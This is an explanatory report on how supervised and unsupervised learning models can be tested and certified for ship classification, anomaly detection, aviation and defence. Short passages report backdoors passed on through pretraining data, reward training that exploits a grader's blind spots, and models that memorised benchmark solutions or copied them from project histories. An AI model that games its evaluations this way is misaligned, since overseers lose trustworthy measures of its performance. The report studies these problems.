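*Randomised smoothing* gives a weaker certificate but works for large networks, whatever their internal design. Engineers make thousands of copies of a photograph, add different random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them, and take the most common answer. If the classifier labels nearly all the copies "ferry", a small change to the original photograph can't shift enough answers to change the result.

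*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how large that change can be. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and the sample shows with 99.9% confidence that at least 97.7% of all possible noisy copies get the answer "ferry". In a bell curve, 97.7% of values lie below two standard deviations above the average, so the certified radius is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, and no change smaller than this can alter the vote.

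A radius of 0.5 is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and if the change is spread evenly, each can move by a third of one brightness step out of 255. Changing every value in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by half the scale is a change of about 43, more than 80 times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover a painted hull. It also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier, and it doesn't show that "ferry" is correct. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at this radius.

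### What can be written down

Both methods need a property that somebody can state in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

| Statement | Can the engineers write it down? |
|---|---|
| Classifier: no change of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel value alters the answer for this photograph | Yes |
| Classifier: it recognises every patrol boat | No, because nobody can define a patrol boat in pixels |
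| Detector: changing this vessel's reported speed by up to 0.2 knots doesn't move its score across the threshold | Yes |
| Detector: every track whose implied and reported speeds differ by more than 20 knots scores above the threshold | Yes |
| Detector: it flags every hostile track | No, because hostile intent isn't among the measurements |

The detector does rather well here because its inputs are speeds, distances and turns, so engineers can state properties that cover whole regions of traffic, as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft. Collins Aerospace contributed a similar problem to the competition, with networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of its properties require a prediction to fall within a given range whenever the inputs fall within given ranges. For the classifier, engineers can mostly prove only that small changes to particular photographs don't affect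 the result. Those proofs don't cover a disguised boat, because the disguise changes the photograph too much.

Anyone who can write down the 20-knot property can also program it as a simple rule, without a trained model. The proof is useful when engineers want a learned detector for other reasons and need to be sure that it never misses something so obvious.

Better tools will not make the last row of the table provable, because a smuggler can copy an innocent yachtsman's track exactly, and the detector must then flag both tracks or neither.

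## Where do foundation models, trained first without labels, fit?

Engineers who build a ship classifier today often adapt a *foundation model*, a large model that someone else has trained on broad, mostly unlabelled data. The language models behind chatbots are foundation models too. Their training usually combines supervised and unsupervised learning, so we can infer little from either term about what their engineers can guarantee.

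### Training in stages

Training begins with *pretraining*, which uses self-supervised learning. A language model receives the start of a text, such as "the ferry left the harbour at", and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The cost function is the same as the ship classifier's, except that the label is the actual next word. Each prediction has a right answer, as in supervised learning, but the answer comes from the text, so no person has to add it. Users will not ask the model to do this prediction task.

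For images, one method hides parts of a picture and trains the network to predict them. Another crops, flips and blurs the same picture and trains the network to produce similar features for every version. Engineers choose these alterations, which matter as much as the choice of distance measure in clustering. If the blurring removes a patrol boat's deck gun, the network may learn to ignore deck guns.

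Next, engineers tune the model on labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with ship classes or questions paired with human-written answers. Language models often then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

| Stage | What a test on new data can limit | What that leaves open |
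|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | Average error in predicting hidden parts of the data | Whether the features separate tankers from ferries |
| Tuning on labelled examples | Error rate on the labelled task | Performance in conditions missing from the test |
| Reinforcement learning | How far the average score falls short | Whether high-scoring answers are good ones |

Each stage of training changes the model's parameters, so test results, mathematical proofs and experience in service don't carry over from one stage to the next. Evidence of good process does accumulate, but there is little of it for pretraining, because nobody can inspect several billion images one by one.

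### A ship classifier on a pretrained model

Suppose the station attaches a small classifier to a pretrained image model, trains it on labelled photographs, and gets 30 errors on the 3,000 test photographs. The 1.4% limit still applies, but only if the test photographs played no part in training, including pretraining. This is hard to confirm if the model's supplier collected its images from the web and the station's photographs were ever online.

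If the engineers leave the pretrained model unchanged, bounds calculated from the training data also get tighter. Suppose the model turns each photograph into 384 features and the engineers train only a flat boundary between patrol boats and everything else. The boundary has a VC dimension of 385, compared with about 280 million for the whole network discussed earlier. With 14,000 training photographs, the classical bound on the generalisation gap is below 40 percentage points. It is no longer vacuous, but it is still far looser than the limit from the test.

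Foundation models are attractive mainly because engineers need fewer labels. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) measured this reduction at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using ATRNet-STAR radar images of 40 vehicle types. All the models in this table started from the same public model, trained on ordinary web images. Two had further self-supervised training on radar images. Inkawhich then used labels to adapt each model, training about 1.35 million added parameters and leaving the original 86 million unchanged.

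| Unlabelled data in pretraining | 10 labels per type | 100 labels per type | All labels | New scenes | New viewing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 14.8% | 61.5% | 98.6% | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| Also 110,000 radar images from other collections | 22.1% | 60.5% | 98.2% | 27.1% | 36.6% |
| Also 68,000 radar images from this collection | 51.7% | 82.7% | 99.4% | 47.6% | 66.0% |

The first three columns give accuracy in familiar conditions. Radar images from other collections helped when there were ten labels per type, but not when there were a hundred. Unlabelled images from the same collection helped much more. For the station, this suggests that years of unlabelled photographs from its own camera may help more than a general model of ships. *SAREO-FM* (2026), a newer model for radar and optical images, also helps most when labels are scarce. On radar images of ships, it beat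 a comparable model by 1.3 points with 40 labelled examples per class and by 0.3 points with 30% of the labels.

Engineers can put labelled photographs they don't need for training into the test set. If 400 (2%) of the station's 20,000 labelled photographs show patrol boats and 100 of those are enough for training, the other 300 can test the classifier. A test without errors would then put an upper bound of 1% on its error rate for patrol boats, instead of the 5% that 60 pictures allow.

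Pretraining helped much less in new scenes. Without unlabelled images from the same collection, accuracy fell to between 23% and 27%, hardly better than the 22.8% that Shaya's networks achieved on new scenes. The 47.6% in the last row came from pretraining with extra unlabelled images, and Inkawhich notes that these included some from the tests under changed conditions. Inkawhich argues that this is legitimate if a user can collect unlabelled images of the new conditions before classifying them. The station's camera collects such images, so the result is relevant to a new season at the same station. It doesn't show how the model would do in scenes that were also missing from pretraining.

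Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six pretrained models on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats from two satellites. One satellite's images show details down to about 1.5 metres, and the other's down to about 20 metres. The researchers left the pretrained models unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. They reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for the three classes. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

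On the sharper images, the best model reached 73.4% when its training images came from the same satellite. Its pretraining was supervised, using a large collection of radar images for object detection. The best self-supervised model reached 58.3%. When the training images came from the other satellite, no model did better than guessing. One classified 64.5% of the ships correctly, but only because it called nearly everything a cargo ship. It recognised 99.8% of cargo ships, 0.3% of fishing boats and no tankers.

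Awais and colleagues also removed one class from training and tested whether the model's features could be used to identify ships of that class as unfamiliar. For tankers, the area under the ROC curve was 0.88 with one satellite and 0.48 with the other. Each figure comes from the best of six models, and a station with no examples of the unfamiliar class couldn't have known which model that was.

A buyer can't simply ask for the most robust model. *RSPDBench* (2026) tested pretrained vision models on satellite images with controlled defects and found that models that ranked high under blur and noise tended to rank low when the brightness scale changed.

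Pretraining can also pass on faults, such as a backdoor from corrupted data, that the station's test will miss unless its photographs happen to trigger them. Buying a second classifier from another supplier may not help, because if both suppliers started from the same foundation model, the two classifiers may well fail on the same ships. The engineers then can't multiply their error rates as though they were independent.

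### Summaries without an answer key

Suppose an analyst at the station asks a language model to summarise 40 pages of patrol reports in one page. Two good summaries may share almost no sentences, so the engineers can't check the output against a single label.

Engineers can still define and count particular errors, such as a statement that contradicts the reports or the omission of a vessel that a patrol marked as suspicious. If people check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no contradictions, the engineers can claim that fewer than 1% of summaries contain one. The claim covers only that error in summaries of similar reports, and it depends on the accuracy of the checks.

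People can judge meaning, but they are slow, miss things and disagree. Even the experts who checked ImageNet labels often disagreed at first, and judging whether a summary omits something important is harder than naming the animal in a photo. Rules are easy to apply and consistent. A program can check that every ship's name in the summary also appears in the reports, but it will reject a correct summary that spells a name differently and accept one that says the wrong ship was boarded.

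A second language model can grade thousands of summaries and cope with different wording. It is in effect a detector of bad summaries, with a detection rate and a false alarm rate of its own. Suppose it catches 60% of bad summaries and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. If 5% of summaries are bad, it will fail

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%

of them. That is almost exactly right, but only because the errors cancel out. If an update to the summarising model doubles the share of bad summaries to 10%, the grader will fail 7.8%, so the change will look much smaller than it is.

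Engineers can correct for this if people have graded a random sample of the same summaries, but they have to repeat the comparison after each update. If developers use the grader's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, training will favour whatever the grader overrates, including errors it can't detect, so the grader's old detection rate will no longer apply.

### Tests the model has already seen

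Language models learn from much of what people have published, which can include the tests used to evaluate them. This *test contamination* breaks the rule that test examples must stay out of training, usually without anyone intending it.

The problem can be serious even in programming tests, which seem easy to grade by rule. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real tasks from public software projects, and a program runs the model's solution to each one against checks the model doesn't see. Three engineers reviewed each task in advance, and developers widely used the scores to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting them.

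OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the checks or the description. In 35.5%, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that nobody had asked for.

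The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole test. But the roughly 82 flawed problems among them are 16% of the test's 500, even if all the others are sound. If an honest programmer could solve none of the 82, that programmer could score at most about 84%. The best published score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of that rise could have come from memory.

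OpenAI looked for contamination by using one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from the description for some problems. Google's model could do this when given only a problem's identification number. Another OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the project's release notes. The audit shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

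OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This may be partly because some checks are so incomplete that they accept partial solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

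In the second audit, engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, while a process that relied mainly on AI models found 27.4%. The difference was largest for incomplete checks, which engineers reported as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the AI-based process in 4.1%. The engineers could consult the models' analysis after forming their own view, so the two results aren't fully independent.

The station can avoid most contamination by testing with unpublished patrol reports written after the model's training ended. It should also make sure the supplier doesn't train later versions on material users submit.

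### Representations that engineers can check

Some researchers hope that learning without labels could make certification easier. The ETH Zurich master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) argues that ordinary networks are hard to certify because their millions of intermediate values have no clear meaning. An engineer can't check whether a network has captured a known rule if no part of the network corresponds to the quantities in that rule.

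Valentin's example is a camera that works out an aircraft's position on a runway. The network should represent sideways offset and heading as separate numbers, and keep both apart from irrelevant factors such as the time of day. It trains on pairs of images that share a factor, and a linear model turns the numbers into a prediction. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't identify such factors, but the pairs supply extra information of the kind they suggested. The thesis also adds checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions during use.

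This design could expose a shortcut. If the number for sideways offset changes at dusk while the aircraft stays on the centre line, the engineers know that something is wrong, even if the average error is small. But the proposed check compares each number with the true offset and heading, so testing still needs labels even though the design reduces the need for them in training. Passing the check also shows only that the factors are separate on the images tested, and they could be mixed again with another runway or camera.

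Valentin limits the argument to a narrow class of problems, mostly from robotics, in which a few measurable quantities determine the answer. Distance and heading are such quantities, and a vessel's speed and turn rate might be too. No short list of measurements defines a patrol boat, so the proposal is more promising for the station's track detector than for its ship classifier.

### What the Pentagon has fielded

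The US Department of Defense is already using language models on a large scale. It launched its GenAI.mil platform with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and DefenseScoop reported less than two months later that five of the six military branches had adopted it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. Over 2 million people used the platform in a single week in September, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the intended uses of ChatGPT.

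The approval cited at the August launch concerned security. ChatGPT and Grok had clearance at Impact Level 5, which allows a system to store and process sensitive but unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. Such tests are necessary, but a secure system can still summarise reports wrongly.

The Pentagon said that Gemini grounds its answers in stored Google search results to prevent *hallucinations*, or made-up statements. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some officials still question the results. Grounding may well reduce hallucinations, but a model can still misread a source, and the source can be wrong. How often this happens has to be measured for each use. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, counted more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the platform by July, each a separate use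 that a general test of the underlying model may not cover. The department was also testing AI agents in parts of its software approval process. If they draft the compliance documents, someone has to check those drafts too, or the compliance record will contain the same kinds of error.

Outsiders have few ways to check how the department uses these tools. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies submit. The Pentagon's test director published DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but it covers a year that ended in September 2025, before GenAI.mil was launched. By contrast, the Air Force Research Laboratory's study of radar models gives accuracy separately for each change in conditions, but it is research, not a test of a fielded system.

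A comparable measurement for summaries need not take much staff time. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, who described loading papers into an AI tool to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If staff then spent 20 hours checking the draft against the papers and recording every error, the tool would still save 175 hours, and the department would have labelled examples for calculating an error rate.

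## What will aviation and space standards accept from each kind?

The maker of new aircraft equipment has to convince a regulator that the equipment is safe, and the evidence required depends on what a failure could do. Engineers work out the worst effect of a failure and give the software a *development assurance level* to match. Level E means a failure doesn't affect safety. The table shows the other four levels, with the failure frequencies that apply to large airliners.

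| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How often it may happen per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | More often than 1 in 100,000 | 26 |

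The frequencies apply to a function of the aircraft, such as showing the pilots their airspeed. The software has to meet the objectives in DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software. These mostly concern how people write and check it. Regulators don't ask for proof that the software alone fails less than once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing couldn't provide it.

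The same model can need different levels in different uses. Suppose helicopter operators use an unsupervised detector that flags unusual gearbox vibration. If mechanics still inspect every gearbox on the usual schedule, a missed fault matters little, and level D may be enough. If an operator wants to skip inspections whenever the detector flags nothing, it needs level A, because a missed crack could bring down the helicopter.

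### Tracing code to requirements

In conventional certification, engineers start from a requirement, such as "warn the crew if oil pressure stays below the limit for five seconds". They break it into detailed requirements, write a few lines of code for each, and record which lines implement which requirement, so that a reviewer can find out why any line is there. The engineers also derive tests from the requirements and measure which lines of code the tests run. A line that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that shouldn't be there.

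Neither check works for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret the network's weights, so they can't link each one to a requirement. Measuring which parts of the network the tests run is easy but pointless, because every input uses every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

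The industry committee writing a standard for machine learning describes the same gap. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people design conventional software for other people to understand, while a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* likewise treats the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

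This problem affects supervised and unsupervised models equally. The ship classifier's labels express the requirements through examples, but nobody can trace any of its weights to a particular label.

EASA uses *learning assurance*, in which much of the evidence comes from the data and training instead of the code. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises to new data and is robust. The usual development process is drawn as a V, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for data and training.

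At level D the gap is much smaller, because DO-178C doesn't require engineers to trace the code to detailed requirements or measure coverage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took advantage of this by starting with a low-risk case. A function from Collins Aerospace recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot makes the decision (Bezzecchi et al.). It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins documented the conditions in which the network should work, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an agreed way of showing compliance. In a case like this, the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, so labelling the data takes almost no effort.

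The FAA's 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Unlike EASA, it doesn't set different limits for models trained with and without labels.

### Level C with labels, level D without

Section B.4 of EASA's concept paper, Issue 02, gives the clearest official statement of the difference. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items, because there is still little operational experience with its guidance and some ways of meeting the hardest objectives at the highest levels aren't available yet. For unsupervised learning, these ways are "even less mature", so EASA will initially accept only level D. Its example is Objective LM-04, which asks for generalisation bounds, the upper limits on how much worse a model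 does on new data.

In practice, a supervised model can support a function whose failure has major effects, while an unsupervised one can support only a function whose failure has minor effects, which is one level lower. Under these limits, an operator could use the gearbox detector to supplement inspections but not to replace them.

Engineers also can't lower a model's level on the grounds that it is only a small part of a larger system. EASA says it will revisit the limits once people have experience with the techniques. Section B.4 leaves open the possibility of unsupervised learning at level D, although Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise EASA's position as accepting only supervised learning.

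### What changes when there are no labels

Issue 02 has a long chapter on learning assurance, and most of its objectives are the same for both kinds of learning. For example, developers have to test the finished model for stability and robustness either way. These objectives differ:

| Objective | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| DM-02: quality of labels | Applies to all labelled data | Applies to the test set only |
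| DM-05: choosing and transforming measurements | Document any transformation | The same, with a warning against introducing bias |
| LM-02: requirements set before training | Include acceptable levels of bias and variance | No levels for bias and variance, and some other requirements may be harder to set |
| LM-04 and LM-14: generalisation bounds | State the bounds, then check them on the test set | The same, but possibly harder to meet |
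| LM-07: choice of model family | Balance bias against variance and show that training is reproducible | No equivalent |

Here *bias* is the error that remains because a type of model is too simple for the task, and *variance* is how much the result depends on which training data the engineers happened to collect. The chapter isn't entirely consistent about them. Under LM-08, developers must show that bias and variance meet the requirements they set earlier, with no exemption for unsupervised learning. But under LM-02, they must set those requirements only for supervised learning, so an unsupervised project has none to check under LM-08.

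It also seems odd to demand evidence of reproducible training only for supervised models, because Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone could greatly change what an unsupervised model learned. Objective LM-11, which applies to both kinds of model, partly fills this gap with an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is, including the effects of random starting values and changes in the training data.

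The most important change is in DM-02, where EASA lets developers train without labels but requires them for the test set. Later performance checks of both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft rely heavily on those labels. For the gearbox detector, somebody would have to find out which test recordings came from damaged gearboxes, so a developer who chose unsupervised learning because there were no records of damage would still have to get some.

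EASA also suggests that developers could label the data sets, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use it to help meet some of the objectives. How much this proves depends on where the labels come from. If the engineers copy the labels from the unsupervised model's answers, this shows only that a second model can reproduce those answers, right or wrong. If inspectors label all the recordings independently, the evidence is much better, but the company could then use the supervised model instead.

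### What EASA has proposed since

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. EASA began turning this kind of guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety while making it easier to introduce AI in other parts of aviation later.

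EASA's proposal for AI in aviation covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and that it doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* doesn't report separate limits for supervised and unsupervised learning.

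The proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from development assurance levels. The gearbox detector is at Level 1 because it only gives advice, but it still needs assurance level A if mechanics skip inspections on that advice.

Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was also still to come. It will connect the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, so manufacturers don't yet know exactly how the framework will apply to their products.

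EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June. It now covers Level 3, or advanced automation, in which people may supervise remotely or not at all. EASA describes this issue as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

An unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two changes that could affect the limits. If a system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA might lower the system's required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also run a system in "shadow operations" to collect data from real service. Both changes are still proposals, and the post is a secondary source.

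Issue 02 therefore remains EASA's latest final statement, so its stated policy still limits supervised learning to level C and unsupervised learning to level D. These limits aren't law, but they have practical force because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA already handles early applications through special conditions based on the concept papers.

### The industry standard

Manufacturers would rather follow an agreed standard than negotiate each case. SAE International, a US-based engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

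The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, for models that don't change in service, up to level C. Developers can't use it if a hazard analysis calls for a higher level. Air traffic systems on the ground have their own scales, where 1 is the most demanding level. The draft goes up to software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3 on these scales, but EASA's Issue 02 initially rules out both, even for supervised learning. An air traffic supplier could therefore comply with the draft and still fall outside EASA's limits.

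In a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE say that allowing only supervised offline learning limits risk because it prevents models from learning in service. This is a good reason to require a fixed model, but not to require labels, since engineers can freeze an unsupervised model too. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a certain level of error. This better explains the requirement for labels, because engineers can check thresholds and error only if they know the right answers.

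The committee hasn't published the standard, ED-324, yet. It received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a new target date of 31 December 2026.

A second issue of the standard is due to cover more techniques. The committee gives reinforcement learning as an example and plans a separate report on it for June 2027. None of the planned reports listed on its page is specifically about unsupervised learning, perhaps because few manufacturers are asking for one. A developer with an unsupervised model therefore can't count on an industry standard for it soon.

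### Guidance with a wider scope

The European space handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. Space engineers have good reason to want unsupervised learning, because satellites send back huge amounts of data about their condition but have few faults to label. The handbook gives advice and doesn't certify anything. Its coverage of unsupervised learning shows that engineers can apply a disciplined process to it, but not that the results are as trustworthy as those of supervised learning.

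Developers use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build an assurance case, starting from the safety requirements of the whole system and working through the data, training, testing and deployment of the model. Each step has to support a claim about safety in a stated use. This structure doesn't depend on labels, but some of the evidence does. The gearbox detector is trained without labels, so instead of showing that its labels are accurate, its developers would have to show something else, such as that the recordings came from healthy gearboxes.

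The wording of an assurance objective can easily imply that labels exist without anyone noticing. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, reworded one of its assurance objectives for autonomous systems in version SCSC-153B because the earlier wording had implied supervised learning. The neutral wording lets unsupervised projects use the objective, but they still have to find evidence that meets it.

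### A matter of principle or of experience?

EASA's wording suggests that its limits reflect a lack of experience. It calls them initial, attributes them to immature methods, and promises to revisit them. The limit on supervised learning has a similar explanation, so on this reading unsupervised learning is just less mature, and EASA will relax the limits on it as the methods improve.

EASA's example supports this reading. Bounds calculated from the training data are immature for unsupervised learning, but EASA notes that they are often too loose for large supervised models as well. For now, EASA allows developers to get bounds from a large test set instead.

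That route doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, as the station's rule for recognising fishing vessels showed. EASA already requires a labelled test set for unsupervised learning, so a developer with a large enough one could meet LM-04 in the same way. EASA doesn't explain why meeting it this way would justify level C for a supervised model but only level D for an unsupervised one.

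But the requirement for a labelled test set also supports the view that the two kinds differ in principle. EASA is prepared to accept training without labels but not verification without them, and for some functions nobody can supply them. A developer can't label the "right" grouping of a fleet's flights if several groupings are equally good, and nobody can collect a representative test set of faults that nobody has yet imagined. Better mathematics won't change this, and a longer service record may not help much if the detector's misses are never discovered.

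Both readings are therefore right about different functions, but the limits should depend on whether somebody can establish the right answer for enough realistic cases, not on whether the developers used labels in training. A regulator could reasonably treat an unsupervised model like a supervised one when its function has checkable answers, and keep stricter limits for a detector that is meant to find anything unusual. Until regulators make that distinction, a blanket limit at level D is cautious and easy to apply, and it does little harm if few applicants want to go higher.

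The gearbox detector could benefit from such a change. Mechanics eventually take gearboxes apart and find out whether the detector was right. If they open 300 randomly chosen gearboxes that it passed as normal and find no damage, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the gearboxes it passes are damaged. To claim a detection rate of at least 90%, they would also need 29 independent and representative damaged gearboxes, all of them flagged, as with the smugglers. A large fleet might supply these within a few years, as long as the operators keep inspecting gearboxes that the detector passes.

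## How do defence organisations test and assure each kind?

EASA sets separate limits for supervised and unsupervised models, but defence rules are less explicit. The US manual on operational testing focuses on supervised learning, and the main British directive mentions neither. Both still require evidence that testers can produce only by comparing a system's outputs with correct answers.

### The American manual and guidebook

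The US Department of Defense tests a system while contractors are developing it (*developmental testing*) and again with military users in realistic conditions (*operational testing*). Its manuals set out what programmes must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI. It covers machine learning in general but focuses on supervised learning as "the most mature area". It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, and it never mentions unsupervised learning. A simple unsupervised anomaly detector therefore seems to fall within its scope, but the manual offers little specific guidance on testing one.

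The manual requires an independent test set in addition to the usual training, validation and test sets. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both measure the finished model the same way, but only the testers have access to the independent set. It must represent real operations and include familiar examples as well as new ones that show how well the model performs when conditions change. Testers should report the error rates for familiar and new examples separately, as the station's engineers did for clear and hazy photographs.

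Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (another name for the detection rate). All three can be calculated only when the right answers are known. Programmes can add their own measures, such as false alarms per day for the track anomaly detector. The manual sets no pass mark for any of them.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) does distinguish the two kinds. It lists anomaly detection and clustering among the uses of unsupervised models, and suggests that a supervised model could generate artificial test data for an unsupervised one. That could help the station, but a model trained on the tracks of three captured smugglers would mostly generate similar tracks.

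The guidebook's most useful advice for unsupervised systems is to measure average performance and search separately for worst-case failures, for instance with a *red team* that uses each result to choose the next test. Testers can try a conventional weapon at several ranges and estimate its performance in between, because its behaviour usually changes smoothly. A learned model, however, may work at 2 and 4 kilometres but fail at 3. Each red-team run that escapes the track detector exposes a weakness, but, as with the staged smuggling runs, the share that escape doesn't estimate the share of real smugglers the detector would miss.

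*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many research methods don't suit American defence programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Contracts under the manual are meant to solve this by giving testers access to the training data, the model and its settings. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, so good scores may not carry over to the mission even when testers have full access.

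### What has changed in Washington since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services' own test agencies run most operational tests, so the cut mainly affects the people who review their plans and results. That review matters more for machine learning, because poor data can go unnoticed when a model scores well.

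In August 2025 the department also moved its chief AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering, who already oversaw guidance on developmental testing. The same official is now responsible for promoting AI and advising on how to test it during development.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth put more emphasis on speed. He listed testing and certification rules among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Most of those models are generative, like the chatbots on GenAI.mil, and the 2024 manual doesn't cover generative models.

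### The British directive

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. In a 2025 report, the ministry calls it its principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI. The directive doesn't use the terms supervised or unsupervised learning, but its diagram of AI techniques includes k-means clustering, an unsupervised method, so unsupervised systems are clearly in scope.

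Developers must define the conditions in which the system will work, set performance targets, and show that it meets them with confidence that matches the risk. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data. They must also test the system at the edges of its operating conditions and show that it behaves safely outside them.

JSP 936 mentions labels only briefly, as one aspect of accurate data. It leaves developers free to train without labels, but they would need labels to test whether a system meets many of the targets they might set, such as a detection rate for smugglers.

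Advice that suits a supervised model can also harm an unsupervised one. The directive suggests that training data might need to over-represent rare classes so that the model learns to recognise them. Extra photographs of patrol boats could well improve the ship classifier, but adding smuggling tracks to the detector's training data would teach it to treat smuggling as normal. The directive allows for this because it recommends that developers judge balance for the particular model they are training.

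JSP 936 also offers a way to assess a detector when nobody knows how many threats it misses. If AI replaces an existing method, developers may be able to argue that it performs at least as well. Suppose the station's operator and the detector each pick out 1% of the same tracks for a year, and inspectors board every vessel that either one picks. They find nine smugglers:

| Picked by | Smugglers found |
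|---|---|
| Both | 5 |
| Detector only | 3 |
| Operator only | 1 |

The detector found eight smugglers and the operator found six, so the detector's detection rate that year was a third higher, however many smugglers passed. But they found only nine different smugglers between them, which is a small sample. The detector alone found three of these, and the operator alone found one. If the two were equally good, the detector would still find at least three of those four about 31% of the time. The comparison also can't rule out that both miss most smugglers.

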